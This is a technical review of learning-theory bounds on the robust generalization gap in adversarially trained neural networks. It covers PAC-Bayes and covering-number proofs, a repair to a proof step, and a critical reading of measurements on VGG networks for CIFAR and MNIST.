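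An attack can raise the training error without changing the bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the attacker can replace an image with any other image of length at most B. Then D = B, and the added term is exactly the ordinary one. But every classifier that uses more than one class fails on nearly every image, both in training and on new data.

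Xiao and colleagues also extended the theorem to a simple residual network, in which each layer adds its input to its output. Such a layer can stretch a signal by at most ‖W_i‖ + 1, and this replaces ‖W_i‖ everywhere in the bound, while the Frobenius norms stay the same. With five layers of spectral norm 1.6, the product rises from about 10 to about 119. The weight matrices of a residual network can be smaller, though, because the shortcut already passes the signal on. (The step that gives every layer the same norm fails here, because rescaling a layer changes its strength relative to the shortcut. A separate noise level for each layer repairs the proof, at the cost of a larger logarithmic term.)

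### Whether the old terms could explain the gap

Before 2023, the bounds for robust learning were much larger than those for ordinary learning and contained extra terms. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these terms arose solely from the mathematics of the proofs and do not explain why robust learning has a larger generalization gap. Three quantities can still differ between ordinary and adversarial training: the length of the inputs, the margin, and the spectral complexity of the trained weights. Xiao and colleagues consider spectral complexity the likely cause of the larger gap, and their measurements on VGG networks (a family of deep convolutional networks) show that it is higher after adversarial training.

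The theorem shows that a valid bound doesn't need κ and A, so their presence in an earlier bound is no evidence that they affect the gap. Gradient lengths could still affect it, however. Suppose two networks have the same norms and robust margins but very different gradient lengths, and their gaps are 10 and 50 points. Both gaps are consistent with a bound of 1.7, or of 600. The bound would rule out such a difference only with enough data to make the bound small. In the rank-one example, even bringing it below 1 would take about 20 billion training images.

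The ordinary and robust bounds are nearly equal for networks with the same norms and margins, but the two generalization gaps may still differ, because each bound is only an upper limit and either gap could be far below it. The case for spectral complexity therefore depends on measurements of trained networks.

The 2023 bound still contains the older ε√d term, as part of B̃. This is consistent with the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, so the term is more than an artifact of the earlier proofs.

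### Correlated noise and the S2O method

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2023 bound to motivate a new regularizer for adversarial training. Its proof allows the noise on different weights to be correlated. This adds the term −Σ ln det R_i to the bound, where R_i is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer i, and replaces the factor L²m ln(Lm) with one that grows with the correlations between the rows and between the columns of the noise matrices. If the noise is independent, the new term is zero and the new factor matches the old one up to constants.

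S2O, short for second-order statistics optimization, is meant to reduce these correlations during training. For a layer of width 1,000, R_i has 10¹² entries, so Jin and colleagues approximate it. They model the noise as a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and approximate that inverse as a product of two much smaller matrices. S2O takes the one that depends only on the activations entering the layer, rescales it to have ones on the diagonal, and penalizes the sum of its squared entries for both clean and perturbed images. To save time, they apply the penalty only to the last layer in their experiments. S2O does not directly penalize the spectral norms of the weights.

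For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the results include the following, in percent:

| Penalty weight | Train, PGD | Test, PGD | Gap | Test, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |

At a weight of 0.1, about three quarters of the narrowing comes from higher test accuracy. Clean accuracy also rises, from 82.41% to 83.65%, and training takes about 20% longer. At 0.3, the gap under PGD narrows further, but accuracy under AutoAttack falls below its level without the penalty. The gains also shrink on stronger baselines. On a WideResNet trained with both TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, S2O raised accuracy under PGD from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%. With a million generated training images, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy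 from 61.0% to 61.4%.

Jin and colleagues never evaluate the bound, so these experiments do not test it. They checked that S2O reduces the estimated correlations, but the theory gives little reason to expect this to help. The noise is introduced for the proof, and one may choose it regardless of how the trained weights are correlated. In their bound every weight gets noise of the same variance, and both correlation terms are then smallest when the noise is independent across weights. Independent noise gives the 2023 bound, which already holds for every network, so reducing the correlations cannot improve the best available guarantee. The gains are evidence that the regularizer works, but it may do so for some other reason.

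Unequal noise can still tighten a PAC-Bayes bound if the proof accounts for which weights matter. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this for the ordinary loss in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They describe how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of weight change and choose the noise that minimizes the divergence, so insensitive directions can receive more noise. Their bounds are comparable to earlier ones or tighter. Such improvements should carry over to the robust loss whenever the noise preserves the margin on every input of length up to B + ε, because the noise then preserves the robust margin too.

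### Bounds for randomized classifiers

Other PAC-Bayes work obtains bounds below 1 by changing the classifier or the risk. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Viallard and colleagues, bounds the risk of a weighted majority vote, using averages over perturbations instead of the worst one. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, keep the worst ℓ2 perturbation but draw the weights at random and classify each image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. The vote limits how quickly the prediction can change with the image, whatever the weights are, so their bound contains no product of spectral norms. They first presented the method at a workshop in 2023, and they report the first nonvacuous robust bounds for neural networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the guarantee doesn't cover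 the single deterministic network that adversarial training normally produces, and each prediction requires many evaluations.

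## Matching the ordinary bound, 2024: one cover for all perturbed inputs

The covering bounds of 2022 grow with the number of weights or with the input dimension, and the PAC-Bayes bound of 2023 has an explicit factor of √m. At the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024, Xiao and colleagues presented a covering bound in which width and dimension appear explicitly only inside logarithms. For the ramp loss, it limits the robust generalization gap, up to logarithms and a small term for the failure probability, to

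(B̃ / (γ√n)) · ∏‖W_i‖ · (Σ_i (‖W_i‖₁ / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here ‖W_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W_i. Replacing B̃ with B gives the first version of the bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved for the ordinary loss in 2017. The theorem allows any set of perturbations, including rotations.

The proceedings contain only a two-page abstract, and the full preprint contains the proof. The proof's central step doesn't follow as printed, but a small change fixes it without weakening the bound.

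### Approximating a matrix with a few single entries

Both the 2017 and 2024 proofs use Bernard Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a matrix by averaging random draws of simpler ones. For example, the absolute values of the entries in the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0, −0.25) sum to 1. Each draw is a matrix with a single nonzero entry: +1 in the top left with probability 1/2, +1 in the top right with probability 1/4, or −1 in the bottom right with probability 1/4. The expected value of a draw is the original matrix. The average of four draws equals it exactly if two are top-left, one is top-right and one is bottom-right. Two draws can't match it exactly, but one top-left and one top-right draw average to the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), which is a Frobenius distance of about 0.35 from the original.

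In general, let the absolute values of W's entries sum to a, so that each draw has a single nonzero entry of a or −a. The expected squared distance between W and the average of k independent draws is at most a²/k. At least one outcome has a squared distance no larger than the expected value, so some average of k single-entry matrices lies within a/√k of W. For the two draws above, this bound is 0.71.

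An m by m matrix has 2m² combinations of position and sign, so there are at most (2m²)^k such averages. An accuracy of δ requires k = a²/δ² draws (rounded up), and the logarithm of the number of candidates is

(a²/δ²) · ln(2m²)

The 2022 weight cover instead gives about m² · ln(3‖W‖/δ). Suppose m = 1,000, ‖W‖ = 1 and δ = 0.1, so that the weight cover gives about 3.4 million. If a = 10, as for a matrix with ten entries of 1 in different rows and columns, sparsification gives about 145,000. If a = 1,000, sparsification gives about 1.5 billion, while the weight cover's figure stays the same. Sparsification therefore gives a much smaller figure for sparse matrices but can give a much larger one for dense matrices.

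### The uniform covering number

For the ordinary loss, Bartlett and colleagues collected the known inputs in a matrix X and applied Maurey's lemma to the product WX. In their first version, the candidates for W are the averages described above and do not depend on X. In the revised version, they first rescale each feature by its size on the training data. This allows the smaller (2,1) norm to replace ‖W‖₁, but makes the candidates depend on X.

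Under attack, X isn't known in advance, so Xiao and colleagues returned to the first version and defined a *uniform covering number*. This is the size of the smallest fixed set of matrices that contains, for every X up to a given size and every permitted W, some W̃ for which W̃X is close to WX. Because the candidates in the first version don't depend on X, Maurey's lemma bounds this number by the same count as before.

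The definition fixes the set in advance but lets the choice of W̃ from it depend on X. For the robust loss, W̃ must be chosen before the input is known. The proof compares a network with its substitute from the cover at an intermediate adversarial example x̄, an input at which they differ at least as much as their robust losses do. That input depends on both networks, so it isn't determined until W̃ has been chosen.

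A small example shows that the order matters. Let a linear unit have weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and use one draw, so that the candidates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and their negatives. The attacker can choose among three inputs:

| Input | Unit | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
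| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each input, one candidate matches the unit's score exactly. But the attacker looks for the lowest score, which is 0.5 for the unit and 0 for each of the three candidates. The negatives are even further off. So a set can contain an exact match for each input and still be off by 0.5 on the robust score.

### One matrix for every input

The repair is to apply Maurey's lemma to W itself instead of WX. The lemma then supplies a W̃ with a Frobenius distance of at most a/√k from W. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so every input x satisfies

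‖Wx − W̃x‖ ≤ (a/√k) · ‖x‖

This W̃ depends only on W, and the inequality holds wherever the attacker moves the input. The number of candidates is still at most (2m²)^k, so the repaired step gives the same bound on the size of the cover as the original one. In the example, (1, 0, 0) is 0.82 from the unit's weights, and the inequality correctly allows an error as large as 0.5. Three draws could reproduce the unit exactly.

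The same requirement explains why the (2,1) norm can't simply replace ‖W‖₁. Consider one unit with 3,072 inputs and a weight vector w of length at most 1, so its (2,1) norm is also at most 1. For w̃ · x to be within 0.1 of w · x for every x of length 1, w̃ must be within 0.1 of w. Covering a ball in 3,072 dimensions that finely takes at least 10^3,072 vectors, a number whose natural logarithm is about 7,100. For a known set of images of length 1, the revised lemma of 2017 gives a cover whose size has a logarithm of only about 870, and this logarithm barely grows with the dimension.

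That rules out a cover that works for all inputs, but an attacker can only reach inputs near the data. For linear classifiers, the more direct argument described earlier bounds the robust loss in terms of the Euclidean norm ‖w‖₂. The 2024 bound uses ‖w‖₁ instead, which is √d times larger when the weights are spread evenly. So the larger norm is an artifact of the proof, at least for linear classifiers.

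### Putting the layers together

Another problem with the candidates is that a single draw has spectral norm a, which may be far larger than ‖W‖, so a substitute network with such layers could magnify errors more than the original does. The usual remedy is to replace each candidate with a permitted matrix within the tolerance of that candidate, or discard the candidate if no such matrix exists. This at most doubles the distance from W and adds no matrices. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same method for a class of functions defined by perturbations of radius ε.

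Suppose that layer i has ‖W_i‖ ≤ s_i and ‖W_i‖₁ ≤ a_i. After the replacement, a tolerance of δ_i requires 4a_i²/δ_i² draws. Choose the substitutes for all layers first, and only then let x̄ be the intermediate adversarial example for the two networks. As in the weight cover, exchanging the matrices one at a time shows that the outputs at x̄ differ by at most

B̃ · ∏s_k · Σ_i δ_i/s_i

The remaining choice is how to divide a total error of ζ among the layers. The number of draws is smallest when δ_i/s_i is proportional to (a_i/s_i)^(2/3). With two layers whose ratios a_i/s_i are 8 and 1, for example, the first should get four fifths of the error. The sum of (a_i/s_i)² divided by the squared shares is then 125, compared with 260 for an equal split. The general result, apart from rounding, is

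ln N(ζ) ≤ (4B̃²/ζ²) · ln(2m²) · ∏s_i² · (Σ_i (a_i/s_i)^(2/3))³

for a loss that changes no faster than the outputs. The square root of this expression has the form R/ζ. Dudley's integral turns it into a Rademacher complexity of at most 4/√n + 6R ln(n)/√n, which has the size stated in the theorem. For the ramp loss with several classes, R is larger by a factor of 2/γ.

The covering bound printed in the preprint lacks the squares on the norm factors. They are necessary because doubling the last weight matrix doubles every output, so a cover with twice the tolerance should have the same size. The formula above meets this requirement because the product of norms and ζ both double, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The printed bound also lacks a factor of n, which it needs because it measures distance over the whole sample while B̃ limits the length of one example. Finally, the preprint divides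 the tolerances by the norms of the earlier layers, but it should use those of the later layers, which magnify an error. The final theorem still has the correct powers.

Using the same substitute for every input allows a slightly sharper result. The error on each training image is proportional to the length of its perturbed version, so B̃ can be the root-mean-square of these lengths over the training set instead of their maximum.

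### Weights spread over many entries

The 2024 bound can still depend on width even though it has no explicit width factor, because ‖W‖₁ can be as large as m^(3/2) · ‖W‖. In the earlier example of five layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, ignoring constants, logarithms and the attack, the bound comes to about 1,600 for orthogonal matrices with entries of equal size and 50 for evenly spread rank-one matrices. With the same omissions, the PAC-Bayes bound gives 50 and 1.6.

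Matrix concentration can remove most of this disadvantage. When the weights are spread out, the errors of a random average point in many directions, and its spectral distance from W is much smaller than its Frobenius distance. Let r be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row or column of W. The matrix Bernstein inequality shows that, up to a constant, the expected spectral distance after k draws is

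√(a · r · ln(2m) / k)

for the values of k that matter here. Repeating the proof with this estimate replaces a_i by √(a_i r_i) and adds a factor of √ln(2m). For the evenly spread orthogonal matrices, a is about 31,600 and r about 32, so √(a · r) is 1,000. The five-layer values fall from 1,600 to 50 and from 50 to 1.6 before logarithms, which matches the PAC-Bayes bound.

The refinement gives no improvement for a matrix with only one nonzero row, because r then equals a. No cover that works for all inputs could do much better in that case without depending on the number of weights, for the reason given above for a single unit.

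### Comparing the robust bounds

With one hidden layer, we can compare all the main bounds, including those that don't extend to deeper networks. Suppose the network has 100 input pixels, 100 hidden units and one output, whose sign gives the predicted class. Let n = 10,000, γ = 1 and B = 5. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.03 can increase the input's ℓ2 norm by at most 0.3, so B̃ = 5.3.

In the dense version, all weights are 0.1 or −0.1, and the first matrix is orthogonal. In the sparse version, ten hidden units copy one pixel each, and the output adds them up with weights of 0.32. All spectral norms are 1. The first layer's other norms are:

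| | Frobenius | (2,1) | ‖W_1‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sparse | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |

The next table gives each bound without constants or logarithms. The third column lists explicit powers of width and dimension, apart from the ε√d inside B̃.

| Bound | Loss | Explicit powers | Main restriction | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh, 2018 | tree substitute | none | bounds a substitute loss | 5.0 | 0.50 |
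| Yin and colleagues, 2018 | semidefinite substitute | none | one hidden layer, ℓ∞ attack | 5.7 | 0.67 |
| Farnia and colleagues, 2018 | one-step attack | √m | smooth activation, gradient at least κ | 17 | 5.6 |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2020 | robust | √(dm) | one hidden layer | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Weight cover, 2022 | robust | √(number of weights) | Frobenius norms | 53 | 17 |
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2022 | robust | √d | loss changes at a limited rate with the input | 106 | 11 |
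| PAC-Bayes, 2023 | robust | √m | ReLU activation | 11 | 3.5 |
| Uniform cover, 2024 | robust | none | uses ‖W‖₁ | 57 | 0.94 |

The row for Farnia and colleagues assumes an ℓ2 attack of length 0.3 and κ = 1, its largest possible value. With κ = 0.01, the dense value would be about 650 instead of 17. The two substitute losses have low values, but, as explained earlier, bounds on a substitute don't limit the robust gap.

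Among the bounds for the true robust loss at any depth, the 2024 bound is by far the best for the sparse network but worse than PAC-Bayes for the dense one. The original 2017 versions of the two ordinary bounds had the same trade-off. Two simple changes to the proofs lower the values in the dense column. Matrix concentration reduces the 2024 value from 57 to about 7, not counting the extra logarithm, and spectral norms reduce the weight cover's value from 53 to 5.3.

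None of the values amounts to a guarantee. When the constants and logarithms are included, the 0.94 for the sparse network becomes a bound of about 650 on a gap that can't exceed 1.

### The ratio B̃/B

The comparison with ordinary learning is more informative than the absolute values. The first version of the 2017 covering bound gives 54 for the dense network and 0.89 for the sparse one. The corresponding robust values are 57 and 0.94, or 6% more. PAC-Bayes bounds for the ordinary and robust loss also differ by 6%. In both cases, the main terms for a network with given weights and margins differ only by the factor

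B̃/B = 1 + ε√d/B

for an ℓ∞ attack, or 1 + ε/B for an ℓ2 attack. As in the linear case, the resolution cancels: if the root-mean-square pixel value is q, the ℓ∞ ratio is about 1 + ε/q, or 1.06 for CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. On MNIST, where q is about a third, a radius of 0.3 gives a ratio of about 1.9 if one ignores the limits on pixel values.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalization have nearly identical complexities. Their theorem supports this for upper bounds that use ‖W‖₁. Contrary to the abstract, their robust bound does not quite match the best ordinary bound, because Bartlett and colleagues had already replaced ‖W‖₁ with the (2,1) norm in their revised paper. For the dense network, the revised bound is 5.4, less than a tenth of the robust bound. The agreement between the two PAC-Bayes bounds better supports the ratio B̃/B, because neither bound had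 its norm replaced in this way.

The ratio also assumes that the weights are equal and that the robust margins equal the ordinary ones. If either assumption fails, the two bounds can differ by much more than 6%.

### Covers from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly extended these methods to other models and attacks. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) uses covering numbers and Dudley's integral to bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity of quantum classifiers. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers attacks on meaningful features of an input instead of individual pixels. One of its margin bounds contains an effective radius R + η√Λ, where R comes from the clean inputs and η√Λ from the attack, similar to B and ε√d in B̃. The paper's covering argument depends on the worst direction of attack, while a Rademacher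 argument sums over all directions and gives a more informative bound in high dimensions.

The sharpest recent result on covers that hold for all inputs counts parameters instead of norms. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, start from the fact that different weights can give the same network function. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes nothing, and neither does reordering the units of a layer. For a network with S parameters of limited size and H hidden units, they prove that the covering number is at most

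(C/G) · ζ^−(S − H)

where G is the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers and C does not depend on ζ. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that S − H can't be reduced in general. As Deng and colleagues point out, the cover applies to adversarial training because it controls the largest error over all inputs.

The symmetries make little difference to the bound. A network with 1,000 inputs and four hidden layers of 1,000 units has about four million parameters. At ζ = 0.01 and ignoring C, the logarithm of the covering number is about 18.4 million without the symmetries. Including them lowers it by about 42,000, or 0.2%.

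The lower bound is more relevant to the norm-based theory. For a fixed network, the logarithm of the covering number grows like (S − H) · ln(1/ζ) as the tolerance ζ shrinks, while the sparsification count grows like 1/ζ². Norms can therefore improve on a parameter count only at coarse tolerances. Dudley's integral can use whichever cover is smaller at each tolerance.

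## What trained networks show, 2022 to 2026: norms, margins and the measured gap

For networks with the same weights and margins, the best matching bounds on the ordinary and robust generalization gaps differ by only about 6% on CIFAR-sized images. The bounds can still explain a large robust gap if adversarial training leads to much larger weight norms or much smaller margins. Xiao and colleagues measured both on VGG networks, beginning with their 2022 preprint. The norms rise under adversarial training, but their growth predicts the size of the gap poorly.

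### Four gaps for one architecture

For the 2026 journal article, Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes. They used VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, each named for its number of layers with weights, and varied the training set size from 10,000 to 50,000 images. Training took 200 passes through the data, and the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001. The ℓ∞ attacks had a radius of 8/255 and used 20 PGD steps in training and 40 in testing.

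The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 include all four combinations of training method and loss, in percent:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Standard | attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The zero in the second row means the standard network failed completely. The attack defeats the network on every training image, so the network can't do worse on new ones.

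The adversarially trained network's robust gap is 48.45 points larger than the standard network's clean gap. Switching from standard to adversarial training widens the gap on clean images by 15.89 points. Attacking the images, with the adversarially trained weights unchanged, adds the other 32.56 points, because the network classifies about a third of all test images, but only 0.02% of training images, correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked.

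### Norm products and margins

To compare the networks with the theory, Xiao and colleagues multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms together and divided the product by the margin. They used the 5th percentile of the margins over the training set, which 95% of training images exceed, so that a few unusual images would not determine the result. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on images perturbed by PGD. Since PGD can miss the worst perturbation, these margins are at least as large as the true robust margins, and a bound calculated from them can be too small.

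Adversarial training gave larger norm products for all four architectures on both datasets. This also held for VGG-16 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit in place of the Frobenius norm. Margins were modestly smaller under adversarial training at the 1st, 3rd and 5th percentiles. At the 5th percentile on CIFAR-10, nearly all the plotted margins lie between about 4 and 8.5, so they vary by a factor of about two, far less than the norm products do.

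Much of this variation comes from depth. On CIFAR-10, the products are around 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ for VGG-11 and around 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for VGG-19, yet the two architectures have roughly the same range of generalization gaps. Xiao and colleagues point out that larger networks naturally have larger norms and that they are interested in the difference between training methods. That is a reasonable way to read the plots, but the bound has no correction for network size, so it rises by several orders of magnitude with depth while the measured gap does not.

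The CIFAR-100 results also show roughly how the gap depends on the number of training images. For VGG-19, clean test accuracy after standard training rose from 32% with 10,000 images to 62% with 50,000, while robust test accuracy after adversarial training rose only from 12% to 21%. If both kinds of network fit their training sets almost perfectly, as the positive 5th-percentile margins suggest, the clean gap fell from about 68 to 38 points, a factor of 1.8, and the robust gap from about 88 to 79, a factor of 1.1. With fixed norms and margins, a bound proportional to 1/√n would fall by a factor of 2.2. Xiao and colleagues warn that 50,000 images are too few to train these networks well on CIFAR-100, which makes trends in the norms hard to interpret.

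### Computed bounds and measured gaps

In a more direct test from their 2023 PAC-Bayes paper, Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19 on three datasets. They computed the full bound for the ordinary loss after standard training and for the robust loss after adversarial training. These bounds use spectral norms, so they avoid some of the looseness of a product of Frobenius norms.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
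|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Ordinary bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |
| Robust gap ÷ ordinary gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Robust bound ÷ ordinary bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

All of these bounds exceed 1, the largest possible gap, so they guarantee nothing. With the same norms and margin, the robust bound for CIFAR-10 would fall below 1 only with about 10²⁶ training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are far too large in practice and say that finding tighter ones is an open problem for ordinary learning too.

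A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it rose and fell with the gap. On each dataset, the robust bound and the robust gap are both larger than their ordinary counterparts, but the increases are not proportional. MNIST has the largest relative increase in the gap, a factor of 8.6, but the smallest in the bound, a factor of 2.4. On CIFAR-100, the gap grows by a factor of 3.3 and the bound by a factor of 49.

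The ratio of the robust gap to the ordinary gap is somewhat misleading for CIFAR-100, because its ordinary gap is already so large that the ratio cannot exceed 4.2. Measured in percentage points, the gap grows by 8.5 for MNIST, 42.2 for CIFAR-10 and 55.2 for CIFAR-100, which ranks the datasets in the same order as the ratios of the bounds do. This agreement across three datasets is mild evidence for the norm-based account.

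The bounds track the gaps less well when individual entries are compared. The robust gap on MNIST and the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 are almost equal, at 9.67% and 9.21%, but the CIFAR-10 bound is more than 40,000 times the MNIST bound. The ordinary bound for CIFAR-100 is nearly six times the robust bound for CIFAR-10, although its gap is less than half as large. The bounds correctly order 13 of the 15 pairs among the six entries, but most of that success comes from distinguishing easy datasets from hard ones, which test error alone would also do.

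The bounds are out of proportion to the true gap partly because they multiply norms over many layers. After removing a factor of 1.06 for the longer inputs, the robust bound for CIFAR-10 is still 42 times the ordinary one. Increasing the norm of each of 19 layers by about 22% would be enough to produce this ratio, but nothing suggests that the true gap would respond in the same way.

(The gaps for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 also differ between the two papers. The robust gap is 51.41% in the 2023 paper and 58.90% in the journal article, so details of training can change it by several points.)

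### Splitting the gap into two factors

In the journal article, Xiao and colleagues try to explain the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 to 58.90 points by splitting each bound into two factors. The fixed factor, C, contains the input length, the radius, the size of the network and the number of examples. The other factor, W, is the norm product divided by the margin and depends on training. They treat each gap as proportional to its bound:

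- clean gap after standard training ∝ C_std · W_std
- clean gap after adversarial training ∝ C_std · W_adv
- robust gap after adversarial training ∝ C_adv · W_adv

On this account, the first increase comes from larger weight norms relative to the margin, and the second from the larger fixed factor. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the larger factor is inherent to adversarial training, while better training methods might reduce the norms relative to the margin.

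The trouble is that the two fixed factors come from different kinds of proof. C_std is B√L/√n, from a refined layer-peeling bound for the ordinary loss. C_adv is (B + ε)m√(L log L)/√n, from the weight cover. Their ratio is

C_adv / C_std = (1 + ε/B) · m · √(log L)

For VGG-19, m is at least 3,072, the number of inputs, so the ratio is more than 5,000. It stays above 5,000 even when ε is zero and the ordinary and robust losses are identical. Nearly all of the difference between the fixed factors therefore comes from the looseness of the weight cover, not the attack.

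A fair comparison uses two bounds with the same form, such as the PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017 and 2023, or the first covering bound of 2017 and the uniform cover that Xiao and colleagues published in 2024. In both pairs, the ratio of the fixed factors is B̃/B, about 1.06 for typical CIFAR images at this radius.

This ratio depends on how bright the images are. Many programs first subtract the average colour, which leaves a root-mean-square pixel value of about a quarter of the full range and raises the ratio to about 1.13. Both are far below the measured ratio of 58.90/26.34, or 2.24. Longer inputs alone would produce the measured ratio only if the typical pixel value were about 6 on the 0–255 scale, which is almost black.

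With a ratio of 1.06, the clean gap of 26.34 points would become a robust gap of about 28, which is 31 points short of the measured 58.90. The weights, and therefore their norms and spectral complexity, are the same in both cases, so within these bounds only the margin can account for the remaining points. The bound for clean images should use the network's clean margin, and the bound for attacked images should use its robust margin, which is never larger. Xiao and colleagues instead use the same W_adv, with the robust margin, for both.

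If the gaps are proportional to the bounds, the clean margin of the adversarially trained VGG-19 should be about 2.1 times its robust margin. Xiao and colleagues report only robust margins for these networks, but the prediction is easy to check by measuring the clean margin. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the bounds can't explain the second increase, even with freely chosen constants.

Proportionality predicts too large a value for the first increase, where the weights change. The clean gap grows by a factor of 2.5 when adversarial training replaces standard training, but the 2023 bounds for the same architecture and dataset suggest that the norms and margins together contribute a factor of about 42. Even if the robust margin accounted for a factor of 2.1, a factor of about 20 would remain. Where the weights stay the same, proportionality predicts too small an increase unless the margins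 differ substantially.

The standard network under attack has a positive bound, C_adv · W_std, but a gap of zero, which is another reason not to read the bounds as proportional to the gap. Xiao and colleagues reasonably set this case aside because the network fits none of the attacked training images, but a poor fit also limits the gap in less extreme cases. For example, a network with 40% robust training error can't have a robust gap above 60 percentage points, whatever its norms.

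The weights may still affect the 32.56 points that appear when the attacker is added. A network with different weights might have a smaller clean gap and also lose fewer test images to the attack. The measurements show only that a difference in norms between two networks cannot, by itself, explain a difference between two losses on the same network.

### Changing the norms with weight decay

Larger norms and larger gaps can occur together without one causing the other, so a better test is to change the norms and see whether the gap changes. Xiao and colleagues did this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

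They first compared adversarial training with and without weight decay on VGG-16 and VGG-19. Weight decay reduced both the norm products and the robust gap. This supports the idea that norms matter, though the two quantities changed by very different amounts. Across all training set sizes, the plotted gaps for VGG-16 lie between about 58 and 70 points, while the norm products span roughly three orders of magnitude. For VGG-19, the gaps cover a similar range and the products span about five orders of magnitude.

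They then trained VGG-16 with weight decay values from 1 × 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³. Training error was lowest at 1 × 10⁻³ and increased with stronger decay. The robust gap was smallest between about 3 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻³. From 6 × 10⁻³ on, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the attack succeeded on at least 5% of the training images. At 9 × 10⁻³ the network had 90% error on both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes.

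The smallest ratio of norm product to margin under adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 4 × 10⁻³. Standard training gave 1.90 × 10¹². (The article calls these values weight norms, but its plot shows the ratio. That also explains why the minimum lies in the middle of the range: the norm product keeps falling as decay increases, but eventually the margin falls faster.)

The strongest useful weight decay still left the adversarially trained network with a ratio about 3.2 times that of standard training, or only about 7% more per layer when spread over 16 layers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights can't fit the perturbed training images, so adversarial training has to find solutions with larger weights, which generalize badly. The rising training error in the sweep fits this explanation. But adversarially trained networks also had larger norms than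 standard ones at a weight decay of 10⁻², where training failed completely. The explanation doesn't account for this, since those networks didn't fit the images.

The sweep is also weaker evidence about generalization than the shrinking gap suggests. Xiao and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for their main experiments because it gave the best robust accuracy. If that also holds for VGG-16, none of the larger values in the sweep improved robust test accuracy over this default, so any narrowing of the gap must have come from lower training accuracy. Suppose that raising the decay above the default lowers robust training accuracy from 100% to 65% while robust test accuracy stays at 40%. The gap then falls from 60 to 25 points with no improvement on new images.

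The comparison with and without weight decay is less open to this objection, because a decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ still allows an almost perfect fit. The 2018 experiments of Farnia and colleagues, who capped the spectral norms directly and raised test accuracy in nearly every setting, are also less open to it. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that excessive norms do some harm, but they don't show that norms account for most of the gap.

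### Batch normalization and the difficulty of the task

Batch normalization could make the norm comparison misleading. It divides each unit's output by its standard deviation over a batch of images. Tripling all the weights entering a normalized layer also triples the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Doing this in 16 layers would multiply the norm product by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, without changing any predictions.

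In a network with batch normalization, the raw weights are a poor measure of how much a layer stretches its input. The normalization must first be absorbed into the weights, by multiplying each unit's weights by the scale that the trained network applies to its output. The resulting network computes the same function without normalization, and its norms can go into the bound. VGG networks for CIFAR-10 often include batch normalization, but neither the 2023 paper nor the journal article mentions it. If the networks had it and the calculations left it out, part of the difference between standard and adversarial training could be an artifact of how the weights were scaled.

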